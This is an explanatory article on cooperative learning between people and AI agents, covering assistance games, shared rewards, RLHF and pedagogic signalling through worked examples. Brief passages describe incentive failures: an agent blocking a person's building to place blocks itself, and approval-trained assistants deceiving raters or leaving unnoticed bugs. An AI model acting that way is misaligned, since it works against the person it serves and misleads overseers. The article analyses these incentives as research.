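# Cooperative learning between people and AI agents, and the role of shared goals in training

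## What does it mean for a person and an AI agent to share a goal?

Cooperative learning between people and AI agents is an area of machine learning in which an agent learns to help a person and is judged by how well the two do together. An agent here is any program that takes actions in an environment, such as one that controls a video game character or a robot arm, or a chatbot whose actions are the messages it sends. Researchers study the problem in cooperative games, robotics and the training of language-model assistants. Much of the difficulty arises because the person usually knows things about the goal that nobody has told the agent.

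*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up a small case of this in a simplified version of Minecraft. The person sees the blueprint of a house as a transparent overlay on the scene. The agent has no blueprint, so it has to work out what to build from what the person does. Both can walk around, place blocks and break blocks. The agent can give some help while knowing hardly any of the plan, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but it needs to know a lot of the plan to add the final decorations.

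This game can illustrate most of the field's basic terms. A *reward* is a numerical score for what has just happened. Here the reward is +1 for each block that someone places or breaks in line with the blueprint, and −1 for each wrong one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, when the north wall is half up, a policy might give a 70% chance of adding a block to it and a 30% chance of standing still. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that tended to lead to more reward become more likely.

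The reward in this game is also *shared*, meaning that one function scores the joint outcome and both parties get full credit, whoever placed the block. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the agent only for its own actions, because that gave the training algorithm a less noisy signal. They warned that this version no longer solves the original problem and could be dangerous, because even when both parties are building the same house, the agent may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

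Training takes far more practice houses than any volunteer would build, so researchers need a substitute for the person. One option is *self-play*, in which the agent trains with copies of itself. One copy gets the blueprint, the other does not, and they build together until they are good at it. Another is *behaviour cloning*, in which researchers use recordings of real people to train a network to predict what a person would do next, given the current state of the building site. The resulting clone can be used as the agent itself or as a human model, which takes the person's place while a separate agent trains.

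When the partner's policy is fixed, the agent's task has a definite solution, called the *best response*, which is the policy that earns the most reward with that partner. If the person always finishes the walls before starting the floor, the best response is probably to lay the floor in the meantime. With someone who does the floor first, an agent with the same policy would end up working in the same spot as the person.

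The best response is hard to find because the agent cannot see the blueprint. A Markov decision process describes a task mathematically in terms of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), part of the state is hidden from the agent, in this case the blueprint. The agent keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each plan the person might have, and updates it as evidence comes in.

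An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose the agent has narrowed the plan down to two houses, one with walls three blocks high and one with walls four high, and gives the taller house a probability of 0.7. Placing a block in the fourth row then has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it is worth doing on that basis. Now the person breaks a block in that row. Suppose the agent's human model predicts that people who want tall walls do this 5% of the time and people who want low walls do it 50% of the time. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood and applying Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the taller house to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.15), or about 0.19. Placing another block in the fourth row now has an expected reward of about −0.62, and the agent does better by taking the row down. Laidlaw and colleagues saw their trained agent do much the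 same. It built the walls too tall, and after the person broke one of the blocks, the agent broke the others.

### Who knows the reward

People use "shared goal" for at least three arrangements, and a result from one may not hold in the others.

In the simplest case, the person and the agent both know the reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a kitchen game of this kind, based on the video game Overcooked, for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points.

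Even so, the score can miss what a particular player wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the kitchen. On one layout, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so making it is a poor way to score. But a player who dislikes onions may still use only tomatoes, and an agent that had learned to maximise the score spoiled that player's tomato soups. Both parties were supposed to know the reward, but the player's actual reward included a preference that the agent didn't know about.

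In the house-building game, only the person knows the reward from the start. The assistance game is the formal model of this situation. Designers can train an agent for it because they also know the reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues sample a house blueprint from a dataset, show it to the simulated person, and have a program score every block against it. The training algorithm uses the scores, but the agent does not observe the blueprint. When the agent later works with a real person, nobody has to score anything, because the agent just runs the policy it learned in training.

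*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers what an agent should take over from a person. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring from someone's behaviour which reward function they are maximising. For example, someone who heads for the coffee machine every morning evidently values coffee. A robot that adopted this person's reward function as its own would score well by getting coffee for itself. Instead, the robot should score well when the person has coffee.

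One solution is to give the robot a single fixed objective, maximising the person's reward, and to treat the person's love of coffee as something the robot has learned about that reward. If the person switches to tea for good, the robot's estimate of the reward was wrong and it must correct it, but its objective stays the same. A robot that had adopted coffee as its own goal would have no reason to switch to tea.

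Often, though, nobody can write the reward down even for training. A program can compare a house with a blueprint, but it has no similar standard for checking an answer to a question about a rash or a cover letter. Developers then reward the agent for a substitute that they can measure, most often the approval of people who look at its output. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual example, developers first train a language model to imitate responses that people wrote. Next, they ask people to pick the better of two responses, and fit a reward model that predicts these choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that preference data are "the proxy signal" because nobody can specify precisely what people want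 from a model's outputs.

The method is still in use. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. The model's system card describes crowd workers who help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection" and other tasks.

In RLHF, the reward is several steps removed from the success of the person the assistant eventually serves. The reward model predicts approval and can predict it wrongly. The approval may come from a paid rater who doesn't need the help being rated, and a rater can approve of a response that turns out not to help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, object that approval of single outputs tends to neglect their later effects. In the building game, this would be like rewarding the agent according to which of two half-built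 walls looked nicer to a passer-by. The agent would probably learn to build good-looking walls, some of them in the wrong place.

The difference between a hidden goal and a substitute is smaller than it looks, however. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train a language-model assistant in an assistance game. Developers would collect many task descriptions, have one language model play a person with one of those tasks, and use another to judge at the end of the conversation whether the task is complete. They expect this to weaken the incentive for deception, because an assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score from the judge. That seems right, but the judge's verdict is also a substitute for success, and it is only as good as the judge. The Minecraft houses avoid this problem because each block can be checked against a blueprint, which leaves nothing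 to opinion. Few of the tasks people give a chatbot can be checked that way.

### What the agent does not know

Economists have long studied a version of this problem, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an artificial agent, unlike the employee, has no desires of its own, so misalignment arises entirely from what the person knows and the agent does not. This holds within their model, where the agent maximises the person's reward by definition. Real training only approximates such an agent, and RLHF uses a reward that differs from the person's. Still, the argument explains why research on shared goals is largely about what the agent does not know.

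One kind is ignorance of the goal, as with the blueprint. The missing knowledge can also be a fact about the world. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, analyses a version in which the person observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant observes only what the person does. Similarly, a passenger who sees the driver turn off early is in much the same position whether the driver knows that a bridge is closed or simply prefers the back roads.

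The agent may also not know how its partner will act, and this can make a team fail even when the agent knows the goal. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in their kitchen when one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. Because of the layout, the best plan is for the person to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup. The person is near the dishes, though, and goes for a dish instead. An agent that assumes an optimal partner expects the person to turn round and fetch the onion, so it keeps heading for its own dish dispenser. Both cooks are then getting a dish for the same soup, and the second pot still needs an onion.

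Self-play has worked well in Go and other competitive games, but that success need not carry over to cooperation. Carroll and colleagues use two toy games to show that an agent that assumes the other player is perfect loses nothing when an opponent makes a mistake, but can lose a lot when a teammate does. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points. When the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch where the pair can earn 8, counting on its partner to make the matching move. When the partner doesn't, they get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

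Researchers can study the two kinds of ignorance separately by giving the agent either the goal or an accurate human model. When the goal is hidden, the two are hard to separate, because the agent needs a human model to infer the goal from the person's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the agent's change of belief depends not only on the action it observed but on the person's whole policy, including what the person would have done under other goals. In the example of the broken block, suppose the agent's human model wrongly predicts that people who want tall walls break fourth-row blocks 40% of the time, perhaps to make windows. After seeing the same broken block, the agent now gives the taller house a probability of 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.15), or about 0.65, so it keeps building a wall that the person has just started to take down.

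The account so far treats the person as the better-informed party. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 model, both parties observe the full state of the world and differ only in that the person knows the goal. In much real work, however, the person knows the goal but not everything the agent has done. A programmer may know what the software is for but never read most of the code an assistant wrote for it. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose reward depends on tests, some of them hidden from the person. That assistant has a reason to look for bugs the person does not notice, because they still lower its final reward. If its reward were the person's approval, an unnoticed bug would not lower it.

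A person who sees less is also harder to learn from, because people's actions depend on what they believe as well as what they want. An agent that ignores this will draw the wrong conclusions from their actions. For example, someone who doesn't fix a crooked back wall may like it that way, or may never have seen it.

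## How can an agent serve a goal that only the person knows?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the assistance game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). To write down a particular game, a designer has to specify seven things. For the house-building task they would be roughly these:

- the set of states, where a state is an arrangement of blocks and builders
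- the actions open to the person and those open to the agent, such as placing or breaking a block
- the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each pair of actions
- the set of possible goal parameters, which here are all the blueprints the person might have (θ is the actual one)
- the reward function R, a number that depends on the state, both actions and θ
- the prior, which is the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, and which both parties know
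- the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a correct block ten steps from now counts for about a third of a correct block now.

The game starts with a state and a blueprint drawn at random from the prior, and only the person sees the blueprint. In each round, the person and the agent look at the building site and choose their actions at the same time. For example, the person might place a block at a corner while the agent clears some earth. Both get credit for the same reward, each sees what the other did, and the site changes before the next round. The blueprint stays the same throughout.

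In this definition, the agent is judged by the reward but cannot use it to infer the goal, because its policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen. If it could also see the reward, it could place a block anywhere and find out at once whether the blueprint had one there. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let their assistant see the reward after each round, but in their version the person's goal can change between rounds, so an old reward may reflect a goal the person no longer has.

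### From a fixed person to a second player

The idea of an assistant that cannot see the goal is older than the assistance game. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the hidden-goal Markov decision process, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) used it to build working assistants in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In this model, the person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list and then takes turns with the assistant. A human model gives the probability π(a | s, g) that a person with goal g takes action a in state s. After each of the person's actions, the assistant uses these probabilities to update its belief about the goal, as in the example of the broken block.

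A very simple assistant can do well in this setting if the person is competent without help, accepts help whenever it is useful, and loses nothing when the assistant offers the wrong help. Shortcuts to folders are a good example, because the person can ignore a wrong one. Suppose the assistant always offers the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their prior probability. Fern and colleagues prove that each wrong offer then removes at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore make at most ten wrong offers, however long the task lasts. They also had people use assistants built on the general model in two game-like environments, and report that the assistants substantially reduced the work people had to do.

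This approach models the person as part of the environment. The person follows a fixed policy, though not necessarily a good one. Their actions depend on the current state and the goal, but not on how much the assistant knows about the goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the person as a player who also chooses a policy. A person in an assistance game can therefore choose a slightly wasteful action because it gives the agent more information about the goal. The reward function doesn't need a bonus for teaching or learning. Teaching is worthwhile when it leads the agent to do more useful things later, since the person receives the full reward for those.

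### Why the agent's belief is enough

A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. Finding such a pair is usually very hard when each party knows things the other doesn't. For example, if two people without phones are searching a large building for a lost child, what one should do next depends on what the other has probably seen, and the other is making the same sort of guess. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a decentralised POMDP, and general methods for solving one take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

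In an assistance game, both parties see the same states and actions, so θ is the only private information. This lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything except θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the agent an action and the person a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "place a block in the fourth row if the walls should be four high, and break one if they should be three high". The person, who knows the actual θ, follows the rule. The coordinator sees what the person did and can rule out every θ for which the rule would have led to a different action.

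The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP, in which θ is the hidden part of the state. In any POMDP, an optimal policy needs nothing from the past except the current belief. The agent sees everything the coordinator sees, so if it knows the rules, it has the same belief about θ. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent uses only the current state and its belief, and the person uses only these and θ.

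The belief is called a *sufficient statistic* because the agent can choose its best action from the belief and the current state of the building site, without remembering how it formed the belief. Suppose the agent gives the taller house a probability of 0.19. If the building site looks the same, the best action is the same whether the agent reached that probability after one broken block or after an hour of watching.

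The problem is still hard because there are so many rules to choose from. If the person has 3 possible actions and there are 10 possible goals, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to consider in each round. Even the model with a fixed person is hard in the worst case. Fern and Tadepalli proved it PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a manageable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But the tasks used in the proof are rather contrived. Fern and colleagues point out that the person's actions in these tasks reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

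More recently, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied how hard it is to play well in a repeated game where each party acts once per round. They found that no efficient algorithm can guarantee the pair more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn in the long run. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are different, as most researchers believe. This too is a worst-case limit, and many everyday tasks are probably easier.

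The same work gives the first efficient algorithms that provably reach the 63%. The assistant can use any of a range of standard learning algorithms. The weakness is that the guarantee also requires the person to follow a particular algorithm, which is a lot to expect of someone who just wants help.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. A person needs office supplies and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The agent starts out believing that all values of θ are equally likely. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The agent watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

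The agent's turn is simpler to analyse because the agent will learn nothing more. The reward is linear in θ, so the expected value of each batch depends only on the average of θ under the agent's belief. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, the agent considers all values from 0 to 1/3 equally likely, so it should act as if θ were 1/6. This shortcut is valid only once the learning is over. An agent that is certain θ is 0.5 and an agent that has no idea what θ is both have an average of 0.5, but only the second has a reason to wait or ask.

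Suppose the agent assumes that the person makes whatever is worth most right away. This *expert demonstration* assumption is common in inverse reinforcement learning. Such a person makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 the choices tie, and the person makes one of each.

If an agent with this human model sees two staples, it calculates an average θ of 0.25. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, while a mixed batch of 50 each has a value of 50, so the agent makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because that is worth 50 and 90 of one kind is worth only 45.

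The person's choice therefore decides both batches:

| The person makes | The agent then makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, the person likes staples very slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a greedy person makes two staples. The agent takes this as a sign of a clear preference for staples and makes 90 more, for a total of 46.92. A person who gives up the 0.02 and makes one of each gets a total of 51.

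According to the table, making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between these two values, whereas a greedy person does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

An agent that knows the person's new policy should still respond as it did before. If the person makes one of each, the agent infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Reading an action as chosen partly to inform is called pragmatic interpretation. The average is still 0.5, so the agent still makes 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, the average is now about 0.22, and the agent's best response is still to make 90 staples. Neither party can improve by changing policy alone, so the two policies are best responses to each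 other. An expert demonstration, by contrast, is not the person's best response to an agent that expects one.

The average gain in this game is small. It approaches 5 points for people whose θ is close to 0.5, but over all values of θ the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because most possible people have a clear preference that greedy behaviour already reveals. The example also proves only a modest theorem, that in some games the expert demonstration is not the person's best choice. Teaching should matter more where greedy behaviour often hides something the agent needs to know.

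Another solution to the example is a code in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". If both parties follow it, a person with θ = 0, who cares only about staples, makes two paperclips and the agent makes 90 staples, for a total value of 90. The total could be 92 without the code, but neither party gains by dropping it alone. If only the agent follows it, the same person makes two staples and the agent makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of 2.

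So a good pair of policies works only if the person follows their own policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person, and they leave open how two independent parties settle on matching policies.

### The 2016 navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested instructive demonstrations on a larger problem, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid while the robot's learning algorithm observed. The robot then started from a random position and had to collect reward by itself. The reward at each spot depended on its distance from a few known landmarks, and θ was the list of weights, positive or negative, that the person attached to the landmarks.

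The researchers compared two simulated people. One was greedy and collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The other chose the route τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) measures how much time the route spends near each landmark, and φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward collected along the way. The second is a penalty for a route that would give the robot the wrong impression, and η sets how much the penalty counts.

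In an example with two good areas, the greedy person went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the best spot was. The instructive person visited both areas, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the true reward.

The full experiment used 500 random sets of weights in each condition, with either 3 or 10 landmark features. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate rather than on the true weights, and measured the estimate's error in two other ways. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. On the two secondary measures, their advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers took to mean that three weights are easier to teach than ten.

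A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the person to be. The robot lost least at a middle setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching the person, while one that expects perfection has trouble telling apart the many sets of weights that share the same best route. If the robot expects slight imperfection, the teacher can show it the difference between those sets.

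Both the teacher and the learner in these experiments were programs. The instructive teacher was designed around the robot's learning algorithm, but real users rarely know how a robot will interpret what they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would teach in this way, but the experiment could not test that. It does suggest that robots should not assume by default that people will give expert demonstrations, since someone who understood the robot would have good reason not to.

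### Learning first or helping while learning

In both examples, the agent learns in one phase and acts in the next. Many systems use this design, called *reward learning*, in which one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on the estimate. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compares this design with an agent that plays the whole assistance game. Its first author, Rohin Shah, explained the comparison in an interview on the TalkRL podcast.

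Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is still at the office. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot can't reach her to ask. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot can make that first, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

To compare this plan with the alternatives, suppose the right pie earns 9 points and the wrong one earns none. Each hour until the pie is ready subtracts 1 point, and so does asking Alice a question. The crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and Alice will be home in an hour. If the robot considers the three fillings equally likely and just guesses, its expected score is 9/3 − 2 = 1. If it waits for Alice, asks her what she wants and then spends two hours making the pie, it scores 9 − 3 − 1 = 5. If it makes the crust while it waits, it scores 9 − 2 − 1 = 6.

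The answer changes if Alice nearly always has apple. At a probability of 0.9, guessing is worth 8.1 − 2 = 6.1, and the robot should bake an apple pie without asking. The break-even point is 8/9. Nobody has to write a separate rule about when to ask questions. A question is one of the available actions, and the agent takes it when the answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption. (The off-switch game applies similar reasoning to whether an agent should let a person switch it off.)

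A system with separate modules cannot form the 6-point plan, because the plan alternates between acting and learning. When the robot makes the crust, it is relying on an answer it expects to get later. While waiting for an answer, an agent can often make good use of the time by doing work that every possible goal requires, such as building the foundation in the house-building game.

The second advantage is that the agent can choose questions that are relevant to its actions. Shah imagines a new household robot that sets out to learn its owner's reward function. It starts with a sensible question about dinner time, then asks what colour the owner would paint the house, and later where the owner would want to hide if aliens invaded. All of these answers are part of the reward function, but only a system that also plans its own actions can tell that the aliens are unlikely to affect anything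 it does, and can save that question until it has a reason to ask.

The third advantage is that the agent can learn by watching and help during the same task. In Shah's example, the robot is putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher when it notices the person collecting ingredients for a pie, so it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward-learning system, by contrast, could watch someone make one cake from start to finish and then help with the next.

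*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) includes a small trained example of this third kind. Two agents have ten steps to collect objects, scoring +1 for each object of the target class and −1 for any other. Only one of them, the principal, knows the target. The assistant learned to earn a positive reward itself within those ten steps, and when moving carried a penalty, it earned more than the principal did. In a harder version, the assistant could observe less, so the researchers could test whether it would seek information. The pair averaged 4.7 points in that version, of which the assistant earned 1.9.

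The two designs are sometimes equivalent. Shah and his co-authors show that reward learning is the same as an assistance game in which all communication comes before the agent acts. If Alice were at home when the robot started, and nothing she did later could tell it more about her goal, learning first would work just as well. Shah also distinguishes what a system does from how developers train it. Developers could use human feedback to train either kind of system.

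These claims are about optimal agents. Shah says that the paper is deliberately limited to whether the optimal agent is the one people would want, and doesn't cover how to build it. That is a large omission, because assistance games are hard to solve. Splitting the problem into two modules rules out some good plans, but each module is easier to compute, and the split may well be the better choice in practice for a task with few useful questions to ask.

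### When the agent's own behaviour brings out the goal

An agent can learn a person's goal by asking, as in the pie example, or by changing the situation so that the person's ordinary behaviour reveals more. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies the second approach in a maze, a 7 × 7 grid with locked doors between the cells, where an agent and its partner move one cart together. At every step the agent unlocks two doors, and the partner tries to drive the cart through one of them. The grid contains three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, and only the partner knows where they are.

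At the start of each episode, the agent commits to a policy for which doors it will open when the cart is in each cell. This amounts to choosing a maze for the partner to drive through. The partner is told the layout and plans a route.

Suppose two of the rewards lie along a single corridor, so the cart collects both on every trip. The agent could watch a hundred trips and still not know which is worth more. If the agent instead opens doors that put the two rewards at equal distances in opposite directions, the partner will probably go for the better one first.

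Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, an agent can learn the partner's reward function by using one well-chosen policy. The partner's best response to that policy is consistent with only one reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects what the agent should do. The proof requires the agent to be able to create any environment dynamics, which the researchers call a very strong assumption. An agent that can open two doors at a time has far less control. The proof also requires the agent to see the partner's full policy, including what the partner would have done in cells the cart never reached.

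After each episode, their practical algorithm picks at random a reward function that would explain all of the partner's responses so far and commits to the best policy for it. If the guess is wrong in a way that matters, the partner's response will often show it, and the algorithm discards every reward function that the response contradicts. The agent chooses each policy to help the partner, not to run an informative test, but the resulting variety of mazes is informative anyway.

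In simulations, this agent did much better after a few episodes than standard inverse reinforcement learning based on a single maze. The researchers also tried a partner that made mistakes, but made serious ones less often than minor ones, and showed the agent only the routes the partner took. Extra routes through the same maze improved the agent's estimate of the reward somewhat, and routes through new mazes improved it much more. The results were similar in randomly generated tasks with 200 states.

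In all of these tests, the partner was a program that was given the agent's whole policy before acting. A person who shares a kitchen with a robot doesn't know its policy in advance and sees only its actions as they happen. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave that case to future work.

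## How do a person and an agent come to read each other's actions correctly?

The paperclip game has more than one workable code, and the model doesn't specify which one two strangers should use. To address this, researchers have tried having the parties reason about each other before they act, or play many rounds and adjust to what happens.

### Reasoning about each other

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with reasoning. Their agent works through a chain of four players, each of whom responds to the one before:

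1. A *literal person* picks whatever action would be best if they were working alone.
2. A *literal agent* assumes that it is watching a literal person and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. This is the expert demonstration assumption from the paperclip game.
3. A *pedagogic person* predicts how the literal agent will react to each action, and picks the action that leads to the best joint result.
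4. A *pragmatic agent* assumes that it is watching a pedagogic person.

The agent that actually acts is the fourth player, and it simulates the other three in order to interpret what the person does.

The test case is a small building game in which a person and an agent take turns placing four blocks to make a shape. The person doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the agent learns nothing about the goal from the first block. The agent puts the second block on top of it, which fits both possible goals. Each then has one block left. Goal A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and goal B needs one at the side and one on top. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 point for each wrong one.

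Suppose the person puts a block at the side. A literal person who wants A always does this. One who wants B does it half the time, because either block is a correct next step. If the agent's probability for A was b beforehand, Bayes' rule now gives

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the result is 1/3, so the literal agent still thinks B is more likely. It puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had put a block on top instead, the literal agent would have been certain of B and added the side block, which also completes B. A person who wants A therefore can't stop the agent from completing B on this turn. The same is true whenever b is below 1/3.

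Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call 2b/(1 + b) an *inference ceiling*. The formula already assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so a more rational person would not raise it. The limit comes from the goals themselves, because everything a lone builder would do for A is also sensible for B, so no single action can prove that the person wants A.

The pedagogic person looks one step further, at what the literal agent will do next. If that agent always took its best action, looking ahead would be useless here, because with b = 0.2 the pair would end up with B whatever the person did. So the model lets the literal agent make mistakes, with serious ones less likely than minor ones. At the noise setting used in most of the paper's plots, the literal agent follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and follows a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The person's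 expected rewards are then as follows (these figures are arithmetic from the paper's formulas):

| The person wants | Expected reward for a side block | Expected reward for a top block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants A should choose the side block, since that leaves some chance that the literal agent will do the right thing by mistake. A person who wants B could succeed with either block, but the top is better because the literal agent is less likely to make a mistake afterwards. The pragmatic agent can follow the same reasoning. When it sees a side block, it concludes that the goal is A and adds the second side block, and the pair earns 2 points. The person and the agent have arrived at a code without agreeing on one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this to two people who have to meet without arranging a time and both turn up at noon.

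The code depends on the person following this reasoning closely. If the person chooses as loosely as the simulated literal agent does, a side block raises the probability of A from 0.2 to only about 0.31, and the pragmatic agent builds B as well. If the person is five times as sensitive to differences in reward, the probability reaches about 0.71. The person must also be more precise when the simulated literal agent is more reliable, because the difference in reward between the person's two options is then smaller.

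Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for perfectly rational players, one pass through the chain gives the best possible pair of policies for the whole game if two conditions hold. First, the signals must be disjoint, meaning that each goal has at least one action that a pedagogic person would choose for it, and no such action is shared between goals. Second, after the signal, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the agent had known the goal all along. These conditions are sufficient because the agent learns the goal from one action with no loss of reward, and no pair can do better than one that knew the goal from the start.

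Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm checks both conditions and works out the code in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each party has, which is very fast for an assistance game. But disjoint signals require at least as many actions as goals, which rules out a person with thousands of possible blueprints and few moves. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because it has three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and the person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to send the signal. They leave it to future work to handle signals that narrow down the goal without identifying it.

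Teaching of this kind also appears when researchers solve games outside this class. In a cooking task, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds solutions in which the person chooses her actions to teach the agent her preferences. According to the paper, this works because she knows the agent expects to be taught.

### A person who does not signal

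Many people don't know that. The same reward rules show what happens when a pragmatic agent meets a literal person. With b = 0.2, the expected rewards are (again by arithmetic, this time with both parties making no mistakes):

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal agent | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic agent | 1.2 | 2 |

The literal agent always ends up building B, which is right 80% of the time and earns 2 points when it is. The pragmatic agent gets A right every time. But a literal person who wants B puts a block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic agent takes this as proof that the person wants A and spoils the shape.

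At b = 0.2, the pragmatic agent does better on average only if more than half of the people it works with are pedagogic. For smaller b, the required share is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is about 98% at b = 0.01. When b is above 1/3, the two agents do the same thing. Pragmatic reasoning therefore changes the outcome only when the agent starts out fairly sure of the wrong goal, and the surer it is, the more harm a literal person accidentally does.

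Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the order of these four numbers holds in every game with a shared reward. From best to worst, the pairs are:

- pragmatic agent, pedagogic person
- literal agent, pedagogic person
- literal agent, literal person
- pragmatic agent, literal person

Some pairings of person and agent may tie, as the middle two do in the block game. Each comparison between pairings has a one-line proof. The pragmatic agent is the best response to a pedagogic person, so a literal agent can't do better with that person. A pedagogic person chooses actions with the literal agent in mind, so they do at least as well with it as a literal person does. The literal agent is the best response to a literal person, so the pragmatic agent can't do better with that person. The proof assumes only that the person's pedagogic behaviour is no worse than their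 literal behaviour, and it can be irrational in other ways.

One mistake about the person is worse than the other, but this ranking isn't enough to decide which agent to build, because that depends on how many people are pedagogic and how well the human model describes them. Milli and Dragan studied this using data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people recruited online moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points a step, giving eight possible reward functions. In the literal half of the experiment, participants were paid only for their own points. In the pedagogic half, participants also knew that another person would watch their route, learn from it and then play on a different grid, and that they would get a bonus for that person's points. These participants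 tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

The researchers then had a literal and a pragmatic agent guess the reward function from each route. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic agent did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal agent did with pedagogic ones. Surprisingly, the literal agent also did slightly better than the pragmatic agent when both were paired with pedagogic participants, though that difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic agent used a human model that cognitive scientists had already fitted to these data, so its model was about as good as anyone could have given it.

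One explanation is that some people who were supposed to teach didn't. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of participants in the pedagogic condition, whereas the literal model fit better for about 90% in the literal condition. In simulations where 70% of the teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal, the pragmatic agent's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal agent's barely changed. But at 90% the pragmatic agent would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

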